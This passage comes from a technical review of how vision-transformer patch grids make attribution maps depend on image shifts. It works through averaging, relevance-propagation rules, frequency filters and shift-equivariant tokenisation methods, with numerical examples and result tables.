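If whole-pixel offsets are equally likely, about 40% of the transformations for one image correspond to transformations in the range for the other. This rough estimate is the product of the overlaps in horizontal offsets (25 of 45), vertical offsets (37 of 45) and rotations (seven eighths). The two random samples of 50 will rarely contain the same copy, but they estimate similar averages, an advantage that AttnLRP and LeGrad did not have in the comparison.

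The talk illustrates the problems of existing methods with a harder case, which combines a rotation of 40 degrees with shifts of 50 and 30 pixels. The ranges no longer overlap at that distance, so a measured comparison under such changes would be a better test of the quality of DAVE's maps, though it would still need a control for blur.

Their analysis of the number of copies has a similar weakness. Wróbel and colleagues measured how much the running average changed with each new copy, using 6,000 images, and found that the change fell quickly. If M_n is the average of the first n maps and W_{n+1} is the next map, then

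M_{n+1} − M_n = (W_{n+1} − M_n)/(n + 1).

Dividing by n + 1 makes each step smaller even if the individual maps disagree completely. Comparing two independent averages of 50 copies would better show how much of the map depends on the random draw. There is also a more practical reason for choosing 50, which is that the evaluation scores stopped improving beyond that number.

The rotation range was chosen by checking that the predicted probability changed little within 20 degrees. However, the oscillating deviation described earlier shows that the evidence can change even when the probability is stable. Neither the ablations in the paper nor the conference slides isolate the effect of translation. One figure shows the grid artefacts fading once averaging begins, but flips, rotations and shifts are all introduced at the same stage, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from varying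 the patch phase.

### Averaging predictions over phases

Ercan tested phase averaging on predictions instead of attribution maps. His preprint studies dense prediction, in which a model outputs something for every pixel, such as a class label or a depth. The method, Phase Marginalization, runs a frozen model at several phases, aligns the outputs with the original image and averages them before choosing the labels. Reflected pixels fill the borders. The standard version uses four phases: no shift, half a patch along either axis, and half a patch along both.

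The main comparison used the ViT DINOv3 to label street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The measure was intersection over union averaged over the classes (mIoU).

| Method | Runs per image | mIoU | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 1 | 52.90% | 21 |
| Random shifts within a patch | 4 | 53.00% | 84 |
| Ordinary whole-pixel shifts | 4 | 53.22% | 83 |
| Phase Marginalization | 2 | 53.22% | 44 |
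| Phase Marginalization | 4 | 53.53% | 88 |
| Phase Marginalization | 8 | 53.53% | 176 |
| Phase Marginalization | 16 | 53.58% | 347 |

Using four phases improved the result by 0.63 points. Using sixteen added only another 0.05 points and took about four times the computation. The advantage over ordinary shift averaging was 0.31 points, which Ercan calls modest and claims only for Cityscapes.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of patch phase either, because random shifts within a patch also change the phase, as do whole-pixel shifts that are not multiples of the patch size. Evenly spaced phases gave better results than the other shifts tested. A more informative control would average four copies shifted by whole patches, which would keep the phase the same and still provide the general benefit of averaging several predictions.

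Four phases also helped on other tasks. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, mIoU rose by 0.76 points with DINOv3 and 1.39 with DINOv2. The error in estimating indoor depth fell from 0.651 to 0.628. For models trained on the synthetic street scenes of GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes, the gains were 0.82 points overall and 0.97 in a narrow band around object boundaries with DINOv3, and 1.44 and 1.97 with DINOv2. The somewhat larger gains near boundaries are consistent with the grid mixing different objects within a patch.

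Learning a weight for each phase was less reliable. It improved on equal weights for ADE20K, but it increased the depth error to 0.739, which was worse than a single prediction.

### Averaging before or after the transformer

Averaging the patch embeddings first and running the transformer once would take much less compute. When Ercan tried this on the transfer from GTA5 to Cityscapes, mIoU with DINOv3 fell from 51.94% for a single phase to 44.48%.

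The linearity of the patch embedding suggests a reason. If S_k is the shift for phase k, then, leaving out the constant b,

(1/K) Σ E(S_k x) = E[(1/K) Σ S_k x].

Averaging the tokens at each position therefore gives the tokens of a single image, with the shifted copies superimposed. In the one-dimensional example, the tokens (4, 1), (0, 3), (0, 5) and (0, 7) average to (1, 4), which are the tokens of the blurred signal (0, 0, 0, ¼, ½, ½, ½, ¼). The averaged tokens have a score of 17, whereas the four separate scores average 25. The detail lost to blurring is difficult to recover, and the frozen transformer has to process an unfamiliar superimposed image.

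Blur cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy, which appeared mainly when the models moved from synthetic to real streets. On GTA5 itself, the same variant lost only 2.4 points with DINOv3 and gained 2.0 with DINOv2, but it lost accuracy on Cityscapes with both. Ercan concludes that phases should be combined after the transformer. This agrees with the averaging identity, which requires each gradient map to come from a complete run of the model at its own phase.

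### How many phases a map would need

Ercan's experiments do not test the four phases on attribution, so using them for that purpose is an inference. Segmentation maps mostly have the same label across large regions, so a few phases may be enough for segmentation. Pixel-level attribution maps can contain a pattern that repeats in every patch, and four phases remove only part of it.

With m evenly spaced offsets along each axis, the average of a fixed pattern repeats every P/m pixels. Four phases correspond to m = 2, so a pattern that repeated every 16 pixels now repeats every 8. The ramp (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (2, 3, 2, 3), and a single peak at the centre of each patch becomes four weaker ones. In the example with squared tokens, averaging the maps for shifts of zero and two pixels gives

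(4, 8, 17, 26, 16, 22, 3, 4).

The two bright pixels still differ, with values of 26 and 16, and become equal only after averaging over all four offsets. For 16-pixel patches, averaging over 16 evenly spaced offsets leaves a pattern 4 pixels wide, and averaging over 64 leaves one 2 pixels wide. Averaging over all 256 reduces a fixed pattern to a constant.

Averaging over 50 random shifts leaves about a seventh of the grid pattern's variation, whether the pattern is coarse or fine, while averaging over 64 evenly spaced shifts removes everything except the part that repeats every 2 pixels. Replacing DAVE's random shifts with evenly spaced ones could therefore remove more of the grid with a similar amount of computation.

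## Relevance rules and frequency filters

Some remedies change only the calculation that turns a class score into a map, leaving the model and the image unchanged. Relevance rules change how each layer passes credit backwards, and frequency filters remove fine detail from the gradient. Both can work with a single forward and backward pass, which makes them much faster than averaging over 50 copies.

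### Conservation and the gamma rule

LRP is designed to conserve relevance, so that the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. *NoiseGrad* (2021) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction must also leave it.

Let Rₖ be the relevance of token entry k and pᵢ the value of pixel i. At the patch embedding, the gamma rule gives pixel i

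Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · pᵢ(E[k, i] + γE[k, i]⁺) / Σₘ pₘ(E[k, m] + γE[k, m]⁺),

where ⁺ sets negative weights to zero and γ is a constant of zero or more. For each k, the pixels' shares add up to one, so the pixels together receive exactly Rₖ whatever the value of γ. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule.

Suppose two pixels both have the value 1, their weights are 3 and −2, and the token entry has a relevance of 10.

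| γ | Modified weights | Relevance of pixel 1 | Relevance of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, −2 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.25 | 3.75, −2 | 21.4 | −11.4 |
| 1 | 6, −2 | 15 | −5 |
| Very large | | 10 | 0 |

The total is always 10, but a larger γ reduces the large opposing values that make relevance maps noisy. However, it also biases the maps towards positive evidence.

This benefit depends on the sign of the pixel values. Preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour, so dark pixels become negative. If both pixels have the value −1 and the weights are 2 and −3, the basic rule gives −20 and 30. With γ = 0.25 these become −50 and 60, and with γ = 0.5 the denominator is zero.

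Conservation also does not limit phase dependence. In the one-dimensional example, all weights are positive, so the factor 1 + γ cancels and the gamma rule gives the same maps as basic LRP. Each map sums exactly to the class score at both phases, even though a one-pixel shift reverses which bright pixel receives more relevance.

The within-patch pattern can survive too, because the modified weights are still the same in every patch.

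### Where transformers lose relevance

The gamma rule covers layers that multiply by fixed weights, but transformers also multiply and divide quantities that depend on the image. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that these operations distort the input-times-gradient total. When two such quantities are multiplied, each is credited with the product's full value, so the total is doubled. Layer normalisation drives the total towards zero.

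Dividing a token by its length shows why. The token (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6. If the score is this entry, input-times-gradient gives the token's two entries contributions of 0.384 and −0.384. These add up to zero because making the whole token 1% longer would not change the score. If the backward pass treats the length as a constant, the contributions become 0.6 and 0, which add up to the score.

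LibraGrad applies this remedy throughout the network, holding constant the same normalisation factors, attention weights and gates as DAVE.

Mehri and colleagues tested seven models by deleting the most important parts of each image first and measuring the loss of accuracy. With the correction, the average score for input-times-gradient rose from 30.7 to 45.1 (higher is better). Libra FullGrad+, which adds up corrected maps from all layers and includes the contributions of their constants, reached 64.2, compared with 40.6 without the correction. The correction for normalisation mattered most. On the small EVA2 model, leaving it out reduced the score of Libra FullGrad+ from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving out the correction for attention reduced it to 65.2.

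Mehri and colleagues' results contain exceptions to the improvement they call universal. On MURA, a set of medical X-rays, the correction lowered the input-times-gradient score for ViT-B from 25.5 to 21.6.

Better conservation inside the transformer is unlikely to remove grid artefacts, which remained after the equivalent step in DAVE.

### HiLRP's four operations

HiLRP extends relevance propagation to hierarchical transformers such as Swin, which merge patches between stages. Nishankar and colleagues divide layers into four basic operations, so they don't need to write a new rule for every type of layer.

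| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Patch embedding, patch merging, computing queries, keys and values | Divide relevance by the gamma rule |
| Product of two quantities that both depend on the image | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant and pass all relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gate | Layer normalisation, softmax | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
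| Reindexing | Splitting tokens into windows, cyclic shifts | Return each value's relevance to its original place |

A network conserves relevance if each of its operations does. For this reason, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) had already proposed defining relevance rules for basic tensor operations instead of whole modules.

In attention layers, HiLRP passes relevance only through the values. In an ablation, this retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's rule, which also passes relevance through the softmax. However, HiLRP's rule assigns no relevance to the queries and keys for their role in directing attention. DAVE has the same limitation because it discards operator variation.

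### When relevance moves with the image

HiLRP comes with a theorem on equivariance. Let π be a rearrangement of the pixels, such as a cyclic shift, and let F_ℓ(x) be the tokens at depth ℓ. The theorem has two premises. At every depth, the rearrangement must only reorder the tokens,

F_ℓ(πx) = Π_ℓ F_ℓ(x),

where Π_ℓ is a permutation, and the class score must stay the same. Relevance then moves exactly with the pixels:

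R(πx) = πR(x).

The rules compute relevance only from activations and weights, so reordering the activations reorders the relevance. The theorem does not cover a change of patch phase, because that does more than reorder the tokens.

Nishankar and colleagues confirmed the theorem numerically on an idealised cyclic model, then tested a pretrained Swin-T, which does not satisfy the theorem's premises exactly. When they shifted images by multiples of the attention window, the forward pass drifted by 0.07, where exact equivariance would give zero. HiLRP's maps before and after the shift agreed at a Spearman correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map.

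These shifts keep the patch grid aligned. The smallest is one window of 28 pixels, or seven 4-pixel patches. The result does not cover shifts of one, two or three pixels, which would break this alignment. The seven-patch shift does test a coarser grid, because Swin merges patches in pairs along each axis and a shift by an odd number of patches changes which ones are paired.

The high correlation is encouraging for that coarser grid, though the main text omits the number of images and the sizes of the shifts. Part of HiLRP's advantage could come from multiplying by the pixel values, which necessarily move with the image, so input-times-gradient would have been a closer comparison than the plain gradient. Nishankar and colleagues also found that consistency declined as the forward drift increased, and concluded that HiLRP depends on the model and not just the image. The decline supports their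 conclusion, since a map of the image's edges would have stayed consistent.

### Positional encodings and missing relevance

The theorem's premises do not hold for patch-aligned shifts on ViTs with absolute positional encodings, such as the standard ViT-B and DeiT-B, although Nishankar and colleagues say they hold on plain ViTs. In the earlier example with encodings of 10 and 20, a shift by one whole patch changes the tokens from 14 and 21 to 11 and 24.

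The relevance of the pixels therefore changes. If the score is the sum of the squared tokens, it is 14² + 21² = 637 before the shift. The left bright pixel contributes 4 of the 14 in its token, so its relevance is 4/14 × 196 = 56, and the relevance of the right one is 1/21 × 441 = 21. After the shift, the score is 697 and the same pixels have relevances of 96 and 11. The statement is correct for cyclic shifts of a plain ViT without positional encoding, or with relative encodings that wrap round at the edges.

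In the same example, the pixels receive only 77 of the 637 units of relevance before the shift, and the encodings account for the other 560. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that methods which ignore the encodings' share violate conservation. Their method, PA-LRP, divides each token's relevance between its content and its encoding in proportion to their values, then adds the two parts to give one score per patch.

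Recovering the missing share can make a map less consistent under shifts. Suppose the score is the sum of the tokens, 14 + 21 = 35. The patch contents receive 4 and 1 both before and after a one-patch shift, so their relevance is equivariant but adds up to only 5. Including the encodings brings the total to 35, but the same contents then receive 14 and 21 before the shift and 24 and 11 after it. This happens because the encodings stay at fixed positions in the frame, and a map that conserves relevance has to assign their share somewhere.

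PA-LRP does not preserve total relevance in its final map either, because it discards negative contributions before summing each patch's score. On three sizes of DeiT, it improved on AttnLRP by an average of 3.97 points when Bakish and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, it did worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. Neither test measures how consistent the maps are when the image shifts.

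PA-LRP also has a rule for rotary encodings, which passes relevance through the queries and keys to the rotations. HiLRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it could not use this rule unchanged.

### How much relevance reaches the pixels

HiLRP conserves relevance exactly for tokens but not for pixels. Nishankar and colleagues state that the relevance reaching the pixels sums to between one sixth and four fifths of the class score, although their results for individual models include a value slightly below this range.

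| Model | Pixel relevance as a share of the score |
|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.16 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.13 |

They attribute the loss to using the gamma rule in the patch embedding and in the convolutions at the start of some models. The formula alone doesn't explain this, since the pixels' shares add up to one for every γ. Constants are a likelier cause. If a constant of 1 is added to the contributions of 3 and −2 in the earlier example, it receives half the relevance, leaving the pixels with only 5 of the 10 units.

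Nishankar and colleagues say that conservation holds for every γ, but they concede in their limitations section that it fails on EfficientViT-B2, where relevance inflates sharply as γ approaches zero. They set γ to 0.25, with a lower value for some convolutions. Localisation depends on γ in all their models, so the map depends partly on a setting that the theory does not determine.

The pixel relevance values sum to 0.13, so they can't be read as shares of the whole prediction. Rescaling them to the right total would not show where the missing relevance belonged, but the ranking of pixels may still be useful.

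### High frequencies in gradients

A frequency filter treats an attribution map as a sum of waves and removes those with many cycles per image. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) averaged the frequency content of attribution maps over 1,000 images and found that gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than maps from masking methods.

In convolutional networks, much of the high-frequency power in the gradients came from max-pooling. When max-pooling keeps the larger of two values, the backward pass gives that value the whole gradient and the other none. Average pooling gives each value half, which makes the map smoother. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the high-frequency power in both VGG16 and ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 change also replaced strided convolutions, so the VGG16 result better isolates the effect of pooling. An untrained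 ResNet-50 had a similar frequency profile to the trained one, which suggests that the profile comes from the architecture rather than training.

Muzellec and colleagues also varied the stride of VGG16's pooling layers. High-frequency power was lower with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the rest of the explanation. To choose the cut-off for each combination of network and method, they tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score, defined as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then measured the results on 1,280 other images.

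| Method | ResNet-50, before → after | ConvNeXt, before → after | ViT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.27 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

The ViT gained little except with SmoothGrad. This may be because noise averaging removes speckle and leaves a grid pattern that the filter can remove, but the experiment did not measure the pattern.

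Choosing the filter's cut-off with the same measure used for the final comparison favours the filter, even when the images are separate. In a control, smooth spots at random positions scored −0.018, below the 0.041 for scattered pixels, which makes it less likely that the measure simply gives higher scores to smooth maps. A spot at the centre of the frame would have been a harder control. Filtering made little difference for most methods on μFidelity, which is the same kind of measure as Faithfulness Correlation.

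The patch embedding in a ViT is a convolution with a stride of 16, although Muzellec and colleagues suggest that ViTs benefit less from frequency filtering because they have no max-pooling or striding. ViTs do lack the repeated pooling stages that roughen VGG16's gradients, and smooth filters in the embedding matrix E could keep a ViT's gradients smooth inside each patch. How much frequency filtering helps may therefore depend on the trained values of E.

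### Filtering a 16-pixel pattern

On an image 224 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats identically in every 16-pixel patch consists of a constant plus waves with 14, 28, 42 and so on up to 112 cycles across the image. A filter that keeps only waves below 14 cycles removes all of these waves. It also removes real detail finer than a patch, so a lesion 4 pixels wide becomes a broad spot.

Real patterns are harder to remove because their strength varies with the token gradient. Multiplying a wave of 14 cycles by a strength that varies with 5 cycles produces waves of 14 − 5 = 9 and 14 + 5 = 19 cycles. A filter with a cut-off at 10 cycles removes the 19-cycle wave but keeps the 9-cycle wave, which then looks like a broad feature of the map.

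A narrower filter could remove only the multiples of 14 cycles and keep the other fine detail. This amounts to subtracting the average within-patch pattern from every patch, while leaving the overall mean unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient map (8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8) becomes

(15.5, 18.5, 21.5, 24.5, 9.5, 6.5, 3.5, 0.5).

The correction is too weak for the left patch, which still slopes upwards, and too strong for the right patch, which now slopes downwards.

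### How smoothing hides phase dependence

Filtering and cyclic shifting can be done in either order with the same result. If H is the filter, M(x) the original map and M′ the inverse-aligned map of the shifted image, then

H(M′) − H(M(x)) = H(M′ − M(x)).

The filter therefore removes the fine part of the difference between two phases and keeps the coarse part. For instance, averaging each pixel in the example's maps with the next three flattens any pattern that repeats unchanged every four pixels.

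| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20, 18.5, 15.5, 11, 5, 6.5, 9.5, 14 |
| Shifted by one pixel, then aligned | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 0 | 1.5, 4.5, 9, 15, 13.5, 10.5, 6, 0 |

Filtering raises the cosine between the two maps from 0.29 to 0.62, but their peaks are still three pixels apart. The model still relies mainly on the left bright pixel at one patch phase and on the right one at the other. A stronger blur would merge the two pixels into a single spot and hide this difference. The filter also leaves each map's total unchanged, so a relevance map could be smooth, conserve the score and look consistent even though the evidence behind it changes with the patch phase.

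## Changing how the image is divided into tokens

Relevance rules and frequency filters don't change the tokens, so a ViT that relies on different pixels at different patch phases continues to do so. Other remedies change the tokens by positioning the grid according to the image's content, using overlapping or smaller patches, or replacing the squares with regions that follow outlines in the picture. Each of these designs needs new training, so its attribution maps explain a new model, not the user's original one. The published experiments mostly test predictions, so the consistency of the maps has to be inferred.

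### Choosing the grid from the image

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues keep square patches but let the content of the image determine the patch phase. Their adaptive tokenisation has three steps.

1. Shift the image cyclically to every phase and compute the tokens for each one. A row has P phases and an image has P².
2. Compute a single number F for each set of tokens. F must not depend on the order of the tokens. The sum of their squared entries is one such number, which we can call the energy of the set.
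3. Pass the set with the highest energy to the transformer and discard the others.

With X⁽ᵐ⁾ for the patches at phase m, the tokens are X⁽ᵐ*⁾E, where

m* = argmax F(X⁽ᵐ⁾E), with m from 0 to P − 1.

The proof of equivariance uses the lemma that a shifted row has the same P sets of tokens as the original, up to a cyclic reordering. Apart from this reordering, a shift only changes which phase produces which set. Since F does not depend on token order, every set keeps its energy and the same set is selected. The transformer therefore receives the same tokens, perhaps in a cyclically shifted order. If every later layer commutes with such reorderings, averaging the final tokens gives an exactly invariant class score.

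For the signal (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) with weights (1, 2, 3, 4), the four phases have energies of 17, 9, 25 and 49. The last phase puts both bright pixels at the end of one patch, where the weights are largest, and this arrangement is selected however far the signal is shifted. The class score here is also the sum of the squared tokens, so it is always 49.

| Position of the signal | Gradient map, fixed grid | Gradient map, adaptive grid |
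|---|---|---|
| Original | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 14, 28, 42, 56, 0, 0, 0 |
| One pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 0, 0, 14, 28, 42, 56, 0, 0 |

The adaptive map moves exactly with the signal, as the gradient of any exactly invariant score must. But the within-patch pattern remains. The map still contains the 1:2:3:4 ramp and still drops from 56 to 0 at a patch border.

The ramp also makes the map misleading about the effect of removing pixels. If we set either bright pixel to zero, the model selects the phase that multiplies the remaining one by 4, and the score falls from 49 to 16. Removing either pixel therefore has the same effect, although their gradients are 42 and 56.

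Averaging over shifted copies can't remove this ramp, because the inverse-aligned maps are now all identical and their average is the same map. One could force the grid to each phase in turn and average the resulting maps, but most of them would describe the model's behaviour on grids it never uses for that image.

The pattern also becomes harder to detect, because the chosen grid lies at different places in different photographs. Averaging the absolute scores by position in the original array would mix ramps with different starting points and could produce a flat profile, so the positions have to be counted from the borders of the chosen patches.

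### Windows, merging and relative encoding

A model with attention windows must choose the offset of every further grid in the same way. For each possible offset of the windows, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compute the average length of the token vectors in each window. They choose the offset that maximises a function of these averages. The function's value does not depend on the order of the windows.

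G cannot be the sum, because every token belongs to exactly one window at each offset, so the averages have the same total at every offset. Suppose four tokens have lengths 3, 1, 1 and 3, and each window holds two. The averages are 2 and 2 at one offset and 1 and 3 at the other. Both pairs add up to 4, but choosing the offset with the largest single average selects the second.

Patch merging is a strided convolution, so the same idea applies. The model computes the merged token at every position and keeps the evenly spaced subset with the largest norm. This procedure, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), comes from Chaman and Dokmanić's *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020). Counting relative positions modulo the number of tokens M makes the positional encoding equivariant too, and reduces its table from 2M − 1 entries to M. For segmentation, the model must also record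 every offset it chose so that it can return the features to their original positions.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues shifted an ImageNet picture by one row and one column and compared the tokens at three depths of the network. The ordinary CvT-13 showed large differences, while the adaptive version showed none. The equivariance theorem for HiLRP requires that the tokens only change their order at every depth, so HiLRP's relevance maps for the adaptive version should also move with the image. For both gradients and relevance, this is a theoretical inference, because the experiments did not include attribution maps.

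### Results under cyclic and real shifts

The table gives the ImageNet results relative to the ordinary version of each model. Changes in accuracy and consistency are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, cyclic test | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Accuracy, cropped test | Consistency, cropped shifts | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | +0.9 | 99.98% | +0.4 | +0.8 | −10% |
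| SwinV2-T | +1.0 | 99.98% | +0.3 | +0.8 | −14% |
| CvT-13 | +0.0 | 100% | −0.1 | +0.6 | −8% |
| MViTv2-T | +0.1 | 100% | +0.2 | +0.2 | −20% |

For CvT-13, the paper reports a slowdown of 10.7%, but its throughput figures give 8.1%. Each ImageNet result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. The results still suggest that adaptive tokenisation does not reduce accuracy.

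Consistency rises from 87–90% to practically 100% under cyclic shifts, but by less than one percentage point under cropped shifts, which resemble real camera movement. In segmentation with a Swin-T backbone, agreement between realigned outputs rose to 100% under cyclic shifts, but only from 93.4% to 93.5% under ordinary shifts.

One reason is that the energy depends on the whole image, so new content at the border can change the grid everywhere. Suppose the example signal moves one pixel to the right and a pixel of brightness 2 enters on the left, giving (2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The phase that kept the two original bright pixels together now has an energy of 85, while a phase that separates them has 97, so the model switches to the second grid. The gradients of the original pixels change from 42 and 56 to 32 and 18, which reverses their order, even though the new pixel is four places away.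 Since the method wraps the image to reach other phases, one of the new patches also joins pixels from opposite ends of the row.

The gains under non-cyclic shifts were much larger on the small CIFAR images. Swin-T rose from 86.4% to 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.4% to 87.7% on CIFAR-100. In these tests, zeros filled the gap at the border, and the training images included no random shifts, so the ordinary models had learned less consistency from training. Both differences probably favoured the adaptive models.

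One clear advantage of guaranteeing consistency through the architecture, rather than learning it, is that the guarantee also holds for unfamiliar images. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, the adaptive Swin-T stayed 100% consistent, although its accuracy fell to 52%. A Swin-T trained on shifted images was 94.7% consistent on the same upside-down images.

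Most of the extra running time comes from computing the tokens at every phase. In the Swin model, this raised tokenisation time from 8.4 to 35.9 milliseconds, while the other adaptive modules added at most 8 milliseconds each. Training memory rose by 5 to 16%. Larger patches would require much more computation because they have more phases. Swin's 4-pixel patches have 16 phases, and the 16-pixel patches in ViT-B/16 have 256. Computing all 256 directly takes about 30 billion multiplications, compared with about 17 billion in the twelve transformer layers that follow.

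The adaptive modules can be inserted into a trained model, but the model then needs further training. When Rojas-Gomez and colleagues inserted them into a CvT-13 trained on CIFAR-10, its consistency immediately rose to 100%, but its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 57.4%. Ten epochs of further training raised accuracy to 91.7%, and twenty raised it to 92.4%. This is a limitation for someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, such as the one for chest scans, because the retrained network has different weights and may rely on different evidence.

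### Polyphase anchoring

Ding and colleagues choose the grid before computing any tokens. For patches of width P, they sort the pixels into P² subsets, called polyphase components, each containing pixels spaced P apart along both axes. They find the component with the largest norm, shift the image cyclically until its pixels lie in the top left corners of the patches, and then apply the ordinary patch embedding. They choose the grid in the same way before window attention and the subsampled attention in Twins. They also replace the positional encoding with a convolution that wraps round at the edges.

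The proof is similar to that for adaptive tokenisation. A cyclic shift moves the components without changing their contents, so the same component is selected and the image always reaches the patch embedding at the same phase. The selection only needs the squares of the 150,528 colour values, which takes far less computation than producing 256 sets of tokens. Ding and colleagues criticise APS for the amount of computation it needs, but they give no running times for their own method.

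| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored | Consistency, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 75.5% | 76.4% | 100% |
| ViT-B | 73.9% | 74.6% | 100% |
| Twins-B | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |

The experiment changed both the positional encoding and the anchoring, so the gains on the two plain ViTs could come from the new encoding alone. The benefit is clearer when each image is tested under the worst of 30 small shifts. On that test, ViT-S's accuracy rose 22.4 points to 76.2%, almost its normal level. Ding and colleagues give no consistency figure for real shifts, which do not wrap round. They do report accuracy under transformations such as random cropping, where the anchored models did about as well as the ordinary ones or better.

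Ding and colleagues also measured how much the class scores before the softmax varied over shifts of up to 5 pixels. The variance was almost zero with the anchored models, but with the ordinary models it was clearly above zero for nearly half of the images. Stable scores are more relevant to attribution than stable labels, because the argument for equivariant gradients concerns the score. They did not test attribution maps either.

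### When two grids tie

Both methods choose a maximum, and the guarantee fails when two candidates tie for it. In the example signal, the two components that polyphase anchoring compares tie because each contains one bright pixel. If the method breaks ties by taking the component that comes first in the row, it leaves the grid in place at the original position, and the score is 17. After the signal shifts one pixel to the right, the components tie again, but the same rule gives a score of 9, so the method is no longer invariant.

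A slight difference in brightness restores it. If the right pixel has the value 1.01, the score is about 17 at every shift. If the left one has 1.01 instead, the score is about 9 at every shift. The maps for the two cases, before any shift, are very different:

| Brighter pixel | Approximate gradient map |
|---|---|
| Right | 8, 16, 24, 32, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Left | 0, 0, 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 0 |

These are the same two maps that a one-pixel shift produced on the fixed grid. Anchoring makes the map depend on which of two nearly equal pixels is brighter instead of on position, so a little noise or different image compression could change the map as a shift did before.

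Adaptive tokenisation can also produce ties. For example, with the same weights, a cyclic row of 12 pixels with two bright ones 6 pixels apart has two phases that share the highest energy of 20. The first bright pixel has a gradient of 8 and the second has 32 at one phase, and these values are swapped at the other. Brightening either pixel by 1% selects the phase that gives that pixel the larger gradient, so the gradient map can reverse while the score stays close to 20.

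No rule for breaking the tie can make this map equivariant. The row looks the same after a shift of 6 pixels, so an equivariant map would have to give the two pixels equal scores, but their scores differ under both grids. Exact ties should be rare in photographs, except in blank areas and repeating textures. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues attribute the last 0.02% of inconsistency in their results to ties and limited numerical precision.

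For attribution, near ties matter more than exact ones. Under a cyclic shift, the model selects the same grid however small the gap between the two highest energies, but under a real shift, a small change at the border may be enough to make it select another. It would therefore be useful to report this gap and the chosen phase beside each map. Small gaps are probably common in smooth photographs, because neighbouring polyphase components consist of neighbouring pixels, which are usually similar.

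Near ties also affect explanation methods that alter the image. SmoothGrad's noise can change which grid is chosen from one noisy copy to the next, so the method would average maps from several phases. Integrated Gradients can lose its guarantee that the attributions sum to the change in score, because the gradients along the path do not include the sudden jump in score when the grid switches. With polyphase anchoring, fading the whole image to zero avoids this because it scales all the norms equally, but other baselines may not.

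### Alias-Free ViT

Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT blurs its features before discarding any of them, instead of choosing among grids. The features it keeps therefore change smoothly as the image moves.

A single blur before a 16-pixel stride would remove too much detail. Fourteen positions across the image can represent waves of at most 7 cycles, so the filter would have to remove every wave shorter than 32 pixels. The model therefore reduces the resolution in several steps, each with convolutions, nonlinear functions and a milder filter. A nonlinear layer can turn fine stripes into a slowly varying signal that marks where the stripes are, and this signal can pass through the next filter.

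The remaining layers must also be equivariant to fractional shifts, which softmax attention between tokens is not. Alias-Free ViT uses the attention of XCiT, which compares channels. Write Kᵢ[n] for channel i of the keys at position n, and Qⱼ[n] for channel j of the queries. Their comparison is

Σₙ Kᵢ[n] Qⱼ[n].

If both channels move together, the same products occur at new positions and their sum does not change. A fractional shift multiplies each wave by the same phase factor in both channels, and these factors cancel in the sum. Attention then uses these unchanged sums to mix the channels in the same way at every position, and this mixing commutes with shifts.

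The model also raises the resolution before each nonlinear function and filters the result afterwards. It normalises all tokens by one common standard deviation and has no positional encoding. In a separate test on the small XCiT-Nano, removing the positional encoding alone raised accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%.

The table compares the larger model, XCiT-Small, with its APS and alias-free versions. The last accuracy column counts an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every cyclic shift of up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

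| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Accuracy, worst shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

Choosing a grid works perfectly for whole-pixel shifts, but half-pixel shifts produce interpolated values that are not in any of the original sets of tokens. The alias-free model handles both kinds of shift almost equally well, but takes seven times as long to train as the ordinary model, mainly because it repeatedly changes resolution.

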